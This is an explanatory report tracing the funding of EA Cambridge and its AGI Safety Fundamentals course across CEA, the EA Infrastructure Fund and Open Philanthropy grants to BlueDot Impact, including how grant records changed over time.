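# How EA Cambridge and the early AGI Safety Fundamentals course were funded

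## EA Cambridge, its AI safety course and the bodies that paid for them

Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge) is a group at the University of Cambridge whose members follow effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their careers and money. In 2021 its organisers created AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), an online course about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. In 2022 the course team founded a separate organisation, BlueDot Impact, and took the course with them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) and Open Philanthropy are the funders that matter most to this history. Both the recipients and the funders changed their names or legal form, so the same name in two grant lists can refer to different bodies.

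### The group and the course

EA Cambridge began as a merger of three student groups: Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities; 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; and Future of Sentience Cambridge. They launched the new name with a party at Downing College on Friday 28 April, according to Talks.cam's *EA* listing. The listing has no year, but the date fits 2017.

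From about 2018 the group had paid organisers. They ran talks, discussion groups and "fellowships" (reading courses lasting several weeks), and talked to students about careers. Their best-documented work is AGISF. The organiser Dewi Erwan ran the course, and Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, wrote the curriculum.

The two started planning it in November 2020. Cambridge had a discussion group on AI safety papers, but newcomers could not follow and stopped coming, while experienced members kept explaining the same ideas. Ngo offered to put the basic readings in order. Between January and March 2021, ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tried out the first version, in two groups of five led by Ngo and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Erwan then opened applications online for a summer round, and far more people applied than expected. A third round followed in early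 2022, with separate tracks for technical research and AI governance, and discussion leaders were offered pay.

By that third round, the main course had eight weeks of readings and a final project. Groups of four to six people met with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week. The first half of the course covered reasons for concern, such as why a trained system might pursue goals its developers did not intend. The second half covered proposed solutions, such as training AI on human feedback and studying the inner workings of neural networks, and the last week of readings was on governance.

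Ngo's curriculum was free for anyone to use, but running the discussions took up staff time. Erwan had to sort applicants by what they already knew, fit groups across time zones, train facilitators, book speakers and find another session for anyone who had missed one. Erwan did this without a proper team in the summer of 2021, and later put the lack of one first in a long list of mistakes. Grants to groups like this one therefore pay largely for people's time, which funders often count in full-time equivalents (FTE). For example, 1.5 FTE is one full-time post and one half-time post.

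### From student group to BlueDot Impact

The group got its own company only after those first two rounds of discussions. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)*, the company was formed on 30 September 2021 as Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC. A CIC, or "community interest company", is a UK company form for social purposes. Erwan, who appears on the register as Dewi Erwan Humphreys, controlled it jointly with Eve McCormick. Each held between a quarter and a half of the votes and could appoint or remove directors, according to Companies House.

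Any payment for EA Cambridge before the end of September 2021 must have gone to someone else, either the organisers themselves or another body that held money for them. A database that lists all the Cambridge grants under one recipient does not show this change.

BlueDot Impact's founding announcement described it as a non-profit project founded by the team mainly responsible for earlier rounds of two courses, AGISF and Alternative Protein Fundamentals, the latter about substitutes for meat and other animal products. The team set up the new organisation "so that we could focus solely on the courses". The online courses therefore moved to BlueDot, while the local community stayed where it was.

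Open Philanthropy dates its first support for BlueDot to June 2022, when BlueDot was still a project. Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)* shows that the company did not exist until 27 June 2023, so some other person or body must have held BlueDot's money for about a year. Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC is an obvious candidate because Erwan was one of its two controllers, but the company register does not show who held the money. BlueDot Impact's *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes the company that took over as a UK non-profit limited by guarantee, which means that it has no shareholders and that its members guarantee its debts up to a fixed sum.

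BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists reading groups in Cambridge in 2021 and a "first AI safety course" in 2022. That was the first course under the BlueDot name, but AGISF had already run twice under EA Cambridge in 2021, the second time for participants around the world. The early course's funding therefore has to be traced through EA Cambridge's funders as well as BlueDot's. BlueDot moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. The course became AI Safety Fundamentals.

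The student group carried on in Cambridge with a community manager and a student president. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee* thanks Open Philanthropy for financial support and mentions the Meridian Office, a workspace in the city where the group held events. The company also stayed in Cambridge. Companies House filings show that in June 2023 McCormick stepped down as a director and Robert Harling, who ran the office, joined the board, and that the company changed its name to Meridian Impact CIC on 8 May 2024. It kept its company number, so a grant to Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC and a later one to Meridian Impact CIC are grants to the same legal body.

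Meridian describes itself as "formerly Effective Altruism Cambridge" and offers desks, social events and a base for other projects. But the student society kept the old name, and EA Cambridge's *Effective Altruism Cambridge* (2025) advertised the society's programme for the Easter term of 2025. After 2022, "EA Cambridge" can therefore mean the society or, in older records, the company that became Meridian, neither of which still ran the online course.

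### Other Cambridge names in the grant lists

Several nearby organisations had similar names, similar aims and some of the same people. The Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative (CERI) started in April 2021 to encourage research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Its main programme was a summer research fellowship. At the end of 2022 the organisers moved it into a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and CERI went back to being a student group. At least one member of EA Cambridge's committee worked mainly on running CERI.

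The Existential Risks Alliance (ERA) and the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative share a funding history, but none of that funding was for AGISF. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance* refers to support in March 2022 for an earlier version of the fellowship "under a different name". Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry for student group expenses in December 2023, also refers to support in March 2022. Someone searching only for ERA would miss the fellowship's earlier funding, and someone searching for "Cambridge" could mistakenly attribute all of it to EA Cambridge.

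The Cambridge AI Safety Hub is even easier to mistake for the course, because both are about AI safety. It is a network of students and professionals that runs its own events, programmes and retreats, and Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* treats it as a separate recipient. The hub gives its address as 53 Sidney Street, and Meridian's registered office is at 53-54, but this is weak evidence that they share a budget, since Meridian hosts other people's projects.

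Open Philanthropy made one grant to "Cambridge Effective Altruism" (EA Cambridge) for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme that paired students with experienced research supervisors. This grant could be mistaken for AGISF funding because it went to EA Cambridge for AI safety work. Only its stated purpose shows that the money was not for AGISF.

### The three funders

CEA supports effective altruism groups, runs conferences and hosts the movement's online forum. In 2018 its Groups team set up Community Building Grants (CBG), a programme that pays people to organise local groups. CEA staff ran the programme and advised grantees as well as funding them. According to the EA Forum entry on the programme, they provided retreats, regular check-ins and materials for running a group.

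The EA Infrastructure Fund is one of several funds within EA Funds, a service through which donors pool their money. Donors choose which fund to give to, and the Infrastructure Fund's managers choose which groups and community projects get grants. Either these managers or CEA's Groups team could fund an organiser whom the other had turned down.

Some databases nevertheless give CEA as the source of EAIF grants, probably because "Centre for Effective Altruism" was the name of both a charity and one of its projects. The charity, which housed several projects with their own staff, was later renamed Effective Ventures Foundation. OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* lists both names under charity number 1149828. CEA's *Cookie Notice* (2023) describes CEA as a project of the Effective Ventures group. EA Funds was another of the charity's projects. A database that takes the payer's name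 from the charity will therefore list "Centre for Effective Altruism" beside a grant that CEA's staff did not choose.

The charity's entry on OpenCharities names Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours only as examples of its projects and does not mention EA Funds, so it cannot prove the connection by itself. In *CEA's plans for 2021*, the Centre for Effective Altruism ruled out grantmaking "other than to groups". This exception fits Community Building Grants but not a fund that also backed wider community projects. The safest reading is that, during the period that matters here, one legal entity paid the grants and two sets of people decided who received them.

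The arrangement has changed since, so current descriptions of who decides what are a poor guide to 2021. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now lists its own separate companies in the United States and the UK in *What is CEA*, though Effective Ventures was still a joint sponsor of the CEA project in March 2026, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026). Also in 2026, CEA began handing the evaluation of Community Building Grants to EA Funds, which is to keep them separate from the EAIF.

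Open Philanthropy is much larger and has no pool of small donors. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff investigate possible grants and then recommend them, so its records list grants as "recommended" where another funder would write "made". Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Older records and copies of them often keep the old name, and Longterm Wiki, a site that collects such records, uses both.

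Open Philanthropy also funded CEA. In 2018, the year Community Building Grants began, it recommended a grant to CEA for general support, according to a copy of the record in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. CEA could spend this money on any of its work. CEA's staff chose who received Community Building Grants, but some of the money that reached local organisers this way may have come from Open Philanthropy. Nobody can trace it from the grant record because the general support grant was not tied to a project.

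### Announcements, payout reports, databases and recipients' statements

Funders' announcements are often the vaguest records. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021) reports that CEA had made "several renewal grants and several new grants" through its Community Building Grants programme. This is good evidence that the programme was active in early 2021, but it provides none about Cambridge.

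Payout reports are more useful. In them, the managers of a fund such as the EAIF list the grants they have chosen, usually with the recipient, the sum and some reasoning. Because they come from the people who made the decision, they are the best source for why a grant was made. They are less reliable about what happened afterwards, since a recipient can change its plans or return money after the report is published.

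Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each keep a database listing the recipient, date, amount and purpose of each grant. The two overlap. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* entry for June 2023 describes the same grant as Open Philanthropy's record, in almost the same words, so anyone adding up the two lists would count it twice. Amounts can change later. Good Ventures' entry for CERI has one dollar figure at the top and a different one in the text, with a note that the amount was updated in September 2025. Recipients may also influence the wording. CEA's staff reviewed the 2018 record of their grant before Open Philanthropy published it.

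Recipients' own statements are the best evidence of how they used the money. Meridian, for example, credits an Open Philanthropy grant for its free membership. But these statements tend to be thank-yous, which rarely include a date or a sum. EA Cambridge's committee thanked Open Philanthropy for making "a significant part" of its work possible, but did not say how large a part, in which years, or whether the money came to the student group directly or through the company.

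## What the Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Infrastructure Fund reported

CEA reported its grants to EA Cambridge in staff time and did not state how much money the group received. EA Funds' payout reports for 2021 and 2022 include three grants totalling $380,450. Only the largest, $200,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund in late 2021, is likely to have paid for any of AGI Safety Fundamentals.

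| Date | Programme or fund | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Community Building Grants | One full-time organiser for a year | No public figure |
| October 2019 | Community Building Grants | 1.5 FTE for a year | No public figure |
| May–August 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | Ten summer research fellows | $50,450 |
| September–December 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | Office, facilitators and staff | $200,000 |
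| March–April 2022 | Animal Welfare Fund | Course on alternative proteins | $130,000 |

### Community Building Grants

In *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018), the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000 to people organising local groups. It particularly wanted to help volunteer-run groups move to full-time, paid organisers. By default, a full-time organiser would get $35,000 for a year's living costs and $10,000 for the group's expenses. CEA did not employ the organisers. It normally paid them every quarter and required a short report with an itemised list of their spending. CEA should therefore have had detailed accounts from Cambridge, but its public posts contain no such accounts.

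The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2018) reported that by October 2018 it had made 22 funding offers worth $623,000 in total, or about $28,300 each on average. Eighteen paid people to work on their groups, and the other four covered a project or general expenses. Cambridge got funding for one full-time organiser for twelve months. CEA gave out much more than it had planned, mainly because the applicants were better than it expected. It had also come to think the programme was less likely to do indirect harm.

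A year later, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced in *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) renewals for groups whose first grants had ended. EA Cambridge's renewal funded 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff for one year, 0.5 more than before, subject to CEA's final checks. At the time, CEA was becoming stricter with new applicants and planned to make fewer new grants. It had raised less money for the programme than it expected, was looking for a new chief executive and wanted to keep more in reserve.

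At the 2018 default rate, living costs for the 1.5 FTE would be $52,500, and group expenses of $10,000 to $15,000 would bring the total to between $62,500 and $67,500. That is a reasonable guess at the scale of the grant, but the default was meant for people applying in early 2018, and CEA was still working on a salary policy when it renewed Cambridge's funding. CEA also did not make clear whether Cambridge's grant covered anything besides staff, though for the Czech group it mentioned a community space as well as staff.

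The average grant is also a poor guide. CEA made 30 of these grants in 2019, worth $874,962 in total, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*. The mean was about $29,200, well below the default for one full-time organiser, because many grants were for part-time work or a few months. The October 2019 renewals ranged from 0.6 FTE for three months in Sweden to 1.9 FTE for a year in Czechia, almost thirteen times as much staff time.

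CEA had paid for most of the programme from its own funds until then and was starting to look for outside donors. One was Open Philanthropy, whose September 2019 grant to CEA was partly for community building (Good Ventures, *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)*).

Cambridge's renewed grant would have run out around the autumn of 2020. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had stopped taking new applications that August while it reviewed the programme, but it kept renewing existing grants. In 2020 it also worked with groups on open hiring rounds for organisers in New York City and at Cambridge University. CEA wrote in a 2021 post that these rounds had found strong organisers but had taken a lot of staff time. The post also listed Cambridge among the groups CEA was still funding.

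CEA must therefore have extended the 2019 grant or made another one, so Community Building Grants money was probably reaching Cambridge while Erwan and Ngo planned AGISF and tried it out. CEA's posts do not show how much money there was, or whether any of it paid for Erwan's work on the course.

In the 2021 post, CEA also narrowed the programme. It had 16 groups and wanted to give more help to fewer places, so it drew up a list of 16 cities and countries and another of 17 universities. Cambridge was one of four universities on the list that already had active grants, along with Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. CEA had chosen universities mainly for their record of producing influential people, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to university rankings and to each group's record and plans.

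One reader objected that the cities and countries on the list already had capable organisers who would do fine with money alone, and that CEA should spend its time on smaller communities. CEA replied that about half of these large communities had no paid organiser. The same reader thought it made perfect sense to put top universities first, so the objection did not apply to Cambridge. Groups with existing grants could still apply to CEA for renewal.

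### How CEA judged the groups it paid

CEA scored applicants for its first grants on their ability, their understanding of effective altruism and their group's potential, with equal weight for each. Once a grant was running, CEA looked mainly at what the group's members did with their careers. In the first year, it counted members who got at least as far as an interview for internships or graduate programmes in "priority areas". After that, it would count members who went on to work in those areas. CEA hoped that within a few years the groups would send more than 100 people a year into high-priority jobs.

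CEA started from 80,000 Hours' list of priority careers and broadened it somewhat. It recognised that the measure might lead organisers to push people towards jobs that did not suit them, or to neglect useful work that earned no credit, such as helping other groups. It therefore promised to consider other results case by case, and required organisers to be good representatives of the movement.

A reader whom CEA addressed as Michael raised the main objection in the comments on the EA Forum version of the post. Michael argued that the 80,000 Hours list amounted to work on existential risk, jobs at effective altruism organisations and earning money to give away, so someone who went from doing nothing to working on global poverty, animal welfare, mental health or climate change would not count. CEA would in effect reward groups for agreeing that the far future mattered most. In the movement's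 latest survey, 54% of respondents had named one of those four areas as their top cause. Michael feared that the movement could split over this, and thought CEA should have been more open about it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replied that it had never meant to count only the jobs on that list. At first it had added any organisation with a grant from Open Philanthropy or GiveWell, which recommends charities, but it came to think this was too broad. It now planned to count anyone working for an organisation on the 80,000 Hours job board, which included global poverty and animal welfare organisations, and to judge other cases individually. CEA argued that a fixed list let organisers know where they stood and made the programme easier for donors to assess. It expected the new plan to answer "some (but not all)" of Michael's concerns.

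That seems about right. The job board added two of the four missing causes, but CEA still relied on one organisation's view of which careers mattered, and anyone with a different view had to argue their case afterwards. Another reader pointed out that the measure suited young people better than those with established careers. CEA largely accepted this, though it thought some senior jobs would count too.

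CEA set the measure two years before Erwan and Ngo started planning AGISF, and does not connect the two in its posts. A course that prepared people to work on AI safety would still fit the measure well, and the emphasis on young people was not much of a problem for a university group. It is unclear how CEA would have scored the course, because it counted "group members", and by the summer of 2021 many of the participants lived far from Cambridge.

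CEA's announcement of the 2019 renewals contains no career figures for Cambridge. CEA had said in 2018 that it would renew grants it judged successful, so the renewal is some evidence that Cambridge had done well. CEA had also suggested that the best groups might get more than a year of funding, but none of the groups in the October announcement did. By 2021 CEA described its criteria differently, listing the organisers' past work and plans, how engaged or promising the members were, and how likely the group was to produce more people like them.

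### Grants from EA Funds

*May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues) listed $50,450 for EA Cambridge to pay ten fellows on the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative's eight-week summer research programme. Shared equally, that would have been about $630 a week for each fellow. The fund's managers had a good impression of similar programmes elsewhere and thought one could help people find out whether research suited them. Buck Shlegeris, the manager who assessed the grant, thought it had gone well "based on survey data and my rough sense of the fellows".

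This money appears under EA Cambridge's name, but none of it was for AGISF. By March 2022, AGISF had its own grant from Open Philanthropy for the summer programme, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

The much larger grant came a few months later. In *September-December 2021*, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues listed $200,000 for the new company, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, to "build and grow the EA ecosystem in Cambridge". The money was to pay for an office, facilitators for "various fellowships" and several full-time staff. Shlegeris assessed this grant too, with assistant fund manager Emma Williamson. Shlegeris justified it by the group's record, above all its creation of AGISF, and also found the people running the group "energetic, enterprising, and competent" and was excited to see them try to do more.

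This is the clearest public link between a grant to EA Cambridge and AGISF, but as evidence of the course's value it is only a fund manager's judgement. Shlegeris called the course very valuable without saying how many people had taken it, what they did next or what they would have done otherwise. The organisers had run only the small trial and the summer round by then, so there had been little time for anyone's career to change. Shlegeris was also praising past work to explain a grant for future work. The report doesn't break down the $200,000, so it doesn't show how much went to AGISF, though the timing fits the third round in early 2022, when discussion leaders were offered pay.

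The fund approved 78.5% of applications between September and December 2021, so approval alone is weak evidence of a strong endorsement. The grant's size is stronger evidence, because it made up about 8% of the money the fund awarded across 68 grants in those four months. The largest award that Daniel and colleagues listed under "group organising" was $60,000, and most of the others were under $20,000.

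EA Cambridge's reputation for AGISF also helped it raise money for its other course, the Alternative Protein Fundamentals Program. Greig, Beck and colleagues reported in *March - April 2022* that the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the EA Funds, had granted $130,000 for twelve months of work on alternative proteins. The money paid the course's staff and facilitators. The fund's managers saw a reasonable chance that the course would lead people to spend more years on alternative protein research, which they thought could reduce factory farming.

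Greig and colleagues also expected to learn something even if the course did not work, because the organisers were open about their plans and had published a review of the summer 2021 round of AGISF. They valued the review for its openness and did not cite any of its results. This fund was much more selective than the Infrastructure Fund, approving 29% of the applications that it did not reject at the outset. The $130,000 was for a separate course and is not part of AGISF's income, although the two courses had the same organisers and a similar structure.

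### Two funders for one group

Cambridge was on CEA's list in 2021, but the Infrastructure Fund also paid it. Before May 2021, the fund did not take applications to pay people to run local groups. It started doing so that month, after CEA asked it to consider paying organisers in groups that CEA's own programme did not cover.

The most likely explanation is that the two funders were paying for different things. CEA's programme paid for organisers, while the Infrastructure Fund had a wider remit that included research fellowships, podcasts and new organisations. The $50,450 went to research fellows, so it did not overlap with organisers' pay. The $200,000 was partly for an office and facilitators, and was twice the maximum CEA had said it would normally give through Community Building Grants. Daniel and colleagues also listed it separately from their "group organising grants", which suggests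 they thought of Cambridge as an organisation with several projects.

Even so, both funders may have been supporting the same team if CEA was still paying for staff in Cambridge in late 2021. The Infrastructure Fund's grant was also for full-time staff to work on "movement building projects", which is close to what CEA paid organisers to do. The funders probably knew about each other's grants, since the fund usually asked CEA for its opinion on applications from groups and had taken on two advisers to improve coordination with CEA. But neither explained publicly how they divided Cambridge's costs.

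The fund was more explicit about avoiding overlap with Open Philanthropy. In its November 2021 report, it set out a tentative rule that, by default, it would not fund an organisation that already had an Open Philanthropy grant and planned to ask for another. Daniel and colleagues gave two main reasons. An organisation funded by both could end up with more money than Open Philanthropy had intended, and the two funders would duplicate each other's assessments. They also saw a case for sharing the cost of large organisations fairly between several funders, so they allowed exceptions. An organisation could still apply if something urgent and unexpected came up, or if it wanted money for a purpose that its Open Philanthropy grant did not cover. The rule did not apply to individuals.

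EA Cambridge's $200,000 came in the same months as this announcement. The rule would not have blocked it if the group had no Open Philanthropy grant of its own yet, and the known ones came later. One of these was for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, paid through Cambridge Effective Altruism. From then on, the group would have needed an exception to get more from the Infrastructure Fund if it also planned to apply to Open Philanthropy again. This could help explain why Open Philanthropy became more prominent among the Cambridge funders from 2022, but neither funder gave it as a reason.

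The rule still allowed Open Philanthropy to give money to the fund itself. The fund expected to give away more than $5 million in 2021, but by November it had received only $1.4 million in donations. It had effectively run out of money and was counting on large donors to make up the shortfall. Open Philanthropy had already awarded it $500,000, and later gave a further $4,929,000 for the fund to pass on. Some of Cambridge's $200,000 may therefore have come from Open Philanthropy too, though the fund's managers chose the recipient.

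In *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* (March 2026), the Centre for Effective Altruism gave details of the program's handover to EA Funds. It expected the Infrastructure Fund's next head to run both the fund and the grants program, with Coefficient Giving's money for the grants kept separate.

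## What Open Philanthropy's grant records show

Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot Impact five grants between June 2022 and June 2025. They totalled about $34.6 million as first published, or $32.1 million after Open Philanthropy revised the amount of one grant. All five were for general support, so BlueDot could spend the money on any of its work. EA Cambridge received one listed grant, of £21,200, for a different programme.

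### The grants to BlueDot Impact

| Date | Sum | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | Not stated | General support |
| June 2023 | £300,000 (about $388,890) | Not stated | General support for online courses that help people have more impact in their careers |
| July 2023 | £1,220,321 (about $1,542,364) | Not stated | As in June 2023 |
| August 2024 | £3,867,018 (about $4,977,548), later changed to $2,468,511 | Two years | As in June 2023 |
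| June 2025 | $25,649,888 | Three years | General support for building a workforce to deal safely with transformative AI |

The earliest known Open Philanthropy grant that names EA Cambridge or AGI Safety Fundamentals is from June 2022, and Good Ventures lists it at $2,009,000. It cannot have paid for either of the course's 2021 rounds unless some of it covered past costs.

BlueDot got two grants in the summer of 2023. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists £300,000 for June, and a second Good Ventures entry lists about four times as much for July. Neither entry includes a reason for making two grants so close together. The 2022 money was a year old, so the smaller grant may have kept BlueDot going while Open Philanthropy finished assessing the larger one. The timing could also have been related to the creation of BlueDot's company that June. The two grants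 totaled $1,931,254, slightly less than the 2022 grant.

If the 2022 grant was meant to last a year, BlueDot was getting about $2 million a year at first. The August 2024 grant, as Open Philanthropy originally published it, would have raised that to about $2.5 million. Good Ventures also lists a grant of $25,649,888 over three years, or about $8.5 million a year, which its *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* dates to June 2025. This grant makes up 74% of the total as first published and 80% of the revised total. Most of the money in either total was therefore awarded four years after the course began, so neither total shows what the early course cost.

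The table is probably complete up to June 2025, because each entry from 2023 onwards mentions the grant before it. The 2025 entry mentions the August 2024 grant, the August 2024 entry mentions the July 2023 grant, and so on back to June 2022. A missing general support grant would probably have left a gap in this sequence. No 2026 grant to BlueDot has turned up under Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving. BlueDot may not have needed one, since the 2025 grant should last until about mid-2028.

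A search limited to AI risk could miss all of BlueDot's grants, even though its best-known course was about AI safety. Good Ventures filed the June 2022 grant under "Effective Altruism", but in the same month's list it filed SERI MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". By 2024 BlueDot's grants were under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which covers efforts to get more people working on those risks.

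### What general support hides

BlueDot Impact has taught subjects other than AI safety from the start. In *Course website consolidation*, it lists AI Safety Fundamentals, Biosecurity Fundamentals (on preventing catastrophes such as pandemics) and Alternative Protein Fundamentals among its programmes. BlueDot had trained 3,500 people in 110 countries by then, but did not break that figure down by course.

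Even a figure for each course would not show how Open Philanthropy's money was divided, because some costs are hard to assign to any one subject. For example, BlueDot had several course websites and decided to merge them, partly because separate sites split its technical staff's time. An accountant could allocate the cost of a shared website according to student numbers, teaching hours or staff time, and each method could give AI safety a different share.

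The AI safety course may have received more than an equal share of the 2022 grant, though the evidence for this is weak. The alternative protein course already had $130,000 from the Animal Welfare Fund for twelve months of work, so it may have needed less of Open Philanthropy's money. But BlueDot was free to spend more on the alternative protein course, put money towards biosecurity, or save it for the following year, so subtracting $130,000 from the $2,009,000 would not give the AI safety course's income.

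In 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy described BlueDot as running online courses "aimed at helping people increase the impact of their careers", which could apply to almost any subject. Its 2025 description, in Good Ventures' entry, is about building "the workforce needed to safely navigate transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Most of the 2025 money was therefore probably for work related to AI. But it was general support, and BlueDot was doing much more about AI than running one course.

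BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes two other programmes that the 2025 grant could pay for. The Deep Field Fellowship brings people to San Francisco for eight weeks of full-time AI safety training, with flights, housing and food covered. Its next round is due to start in February 2027, well within the grant's three years. Incubator Week is a five-day programme for people who might start an organisation together, with all expenses paid and up to $200,000 in funding. A place on either must cost far more than a place in a weekly online discussion group. BlueDot may have other donors for these programmes, but the grant's stated purpose would not prevent it from using Open Philanthropy's money.

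### The change to the August 2024 grant

Open Philanthropy first listed the August 2024 grant as £3,867,018, or about $4,977,548, over two years. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) now lists $2,468,511, still over two years, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025. Open Philanthropy also used the lower figure in its list of grants. The five grants total $34,567,690 with the original figure and $32,058,653 with the lower one.

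Good Ventures gives no reason for the cut, and neither Open Philanthropy nor BlueDot seems to have explained it publicly. Open Philanthropy most likely cancelled the second year. The new sum is 49.6% of the old one in dollars, but it could be exactly half in pounds if the exchange rate was slightly different on the day of payment. Half of £3,867,018 is £1,933,509, which would be worth $2,468,511 at about $1.28 to the pound. Open Philanthropy had used a rate of about $1.29 for the original grant.

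The date of the next grant also fits, since Open Philanthropy awarded $25.6 million in June 2025, when the original two-year term had more than a year left. If the two funders were already discussing a much larger grant with BlueDot in February, it would have made sense to drop the second year of the old one. This is a guess based on the dates and the arithmetic. BlueDot could also have asked for less, or Open Philanthropy could have moved part of the money to a payment listed elsewhere.

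A change like this doesn't by itself suggest that a grant went badly. In mid-2025, Open Philanthropy also updated the sums for grants to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and to Yale University. Some of the Cambridge grants went up and others went down. $32.1 million is the better figure for the total awarded to BlueDot because it uses the latest sum for each grant. The older total shows what Open Philanthropy had planned to give in August 2024.

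The change makes duplicates harder to spot. Old and new copies of the August 2024 entry list different amounts, so they look like separate grants. Counting both would put BlueDot's total for that month at more than $7.4 million, three times the current figure.

### Grants in Cambridge

Open Philanthropy made its grant to Cambridge Effective Altruism (EA Cambridge) in March 2023, when BlueDot was already running the online course. The grant was £21,200, or about $25,239, for Cambridge AI Safety Labs. That is less than 1% of what BlueDot received between 2022 and 2024, even using the revised amount for 2024.

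It also seems too little to explain the thanks EA Cambridge's committee gave Open Philanthropy. Some of the money the committee had in mind may have come through other funders, and some may have gone to individuals. For example, Open Philanthropy lists $3,102,272 for its University Organizer Fellowship in September 2022 without naming a recipient organisation. If anyone at Cambridge received any of that money, a search for the group's name would not find it.

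Other payments may be missing because the database is not a full list. Open Philanthropy has a set of principles for deciding which grants to include, and it does not usually publish pages for contracts, as it explained when it made an exception for one on farm animal welfare. The lack of an entry for EA Cambridge before 2022 is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy made no large, ordinary grant to the group, but weaker evidence that it gave no money to any of the group's organisers.

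Much more money went to other bodies in Cambridge, and none of it was for AGISF. Open Philanthropy gave CERI $509,543 for its summer research programme; Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program* dates this grant to March 2022. CERI's successor, ERA, got about $822,620 for a fellowship in January 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship*, and about $767,585 for a fellowship on AI risks in January 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*. CERI's student group got $50,006 in December 2023, and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub got $589,903 in November 2024. The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub got £9,430 in March 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Biosecurity Hub — Biosecurity Course and Club Events*, and another £27,363 that November. Both grants were partly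 for a "biosecurity fundamentals course", which is easy to confuse with BlueDot's. By the latest published figures, these seven grants total about $2.8 million, roughly 110 times the grant to EA Cambridge.

The exchange rate in Open Philanthropy's record of its grant to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub suggests that the record was only partly updated. *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs* originally listed the grant as £164,884, or about $209,765, a rate of $1.27 to the pound. After an update in May 2025, it listed £298,384, or about $589,903, a rate of $1.98 to the pound. The rates for BlueDot's grants were all between $1.26 and $1.30.

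The new dollar figure is $380,138 higher than the old one, which is almost exactly what £298,384 would be worth at $1.27 to the pound. Open Philanthropy therefore probably gave the Hub a second sum of £298,384. Whoever updated the page seems to have added this sum to the dollar figure but replaced the old figure in pounds with it. If so, the Hub got about £463,268 in total, and the page's figure in pounds leaves out more than a third of that.

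The same check works on other Cambridge grants. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Student Group Expenses* (2023) lists $50,006 in the amount field, but £24,551 (about $31,263) in the text. The figures in the text give a normal exchange rate of $1.27 per pound, but dividing the amount field by the same number of pounds gives $2.04. Here the text is probably out of date, given the September 2025 update.

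The dollar figure in a grant record can be wrong. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024) first gave ERA's January 2024 grant as £809,000, or about $1,015,101, a rate of $1.25 to the pound. Another version, Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*, gives the same number of pounds but $832,814, which is only $1.03 to the pound. The version that Longterm Wiki copied has £611,738 and $767,585, which is again $1.25 to the pound, so correcting only the pound figure in the second version would still have left the wrong sum.

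A grant figure can be out of date even if its exchange rate looks normal. Open Philanthropy first listed ERA's January 2023 grant as £815,760, or about $1,014,116, then reduced the figure to £661,720, or about $822,620, in April 2025. Both versions use a rate of $1.24 to the pound, so the old one would not look wrong to someone who hadn't seen the new one. The dates when a record was changed and when someone copied it therefore matter as much as the date of the grant.

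### Money that came through other funders

Open Philanthropy also supported the two funders that had paid EA Cambridge. In September 2019 it granted CEA $1,755,921, partly for Community Building Grants. Some of that money may have paid for the renewal of EA Cambridge's funding a month later.

Most of Open Philanthropy's $1,755,921 grant cannot have gone to EA Cambridge. Going by CEA's default rates, the Cambridge renewal was worth less than 4% of that amount. In 2019, the whole Community Building Grants programme gave out only about half as much as the grant. Counting the full grant as Cambridge's income would include money for CEA's own work and for local groups in many other places.

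The second route was through the EA Infrastructure Fund. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CEA $500,000 for the fund. According to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, the fund intended to pass the money on to work that would increase effective altruism projects' access to talent, capital and knowledge. The fund made its $200,000 grant to EA Cambridge between September and December 2021.

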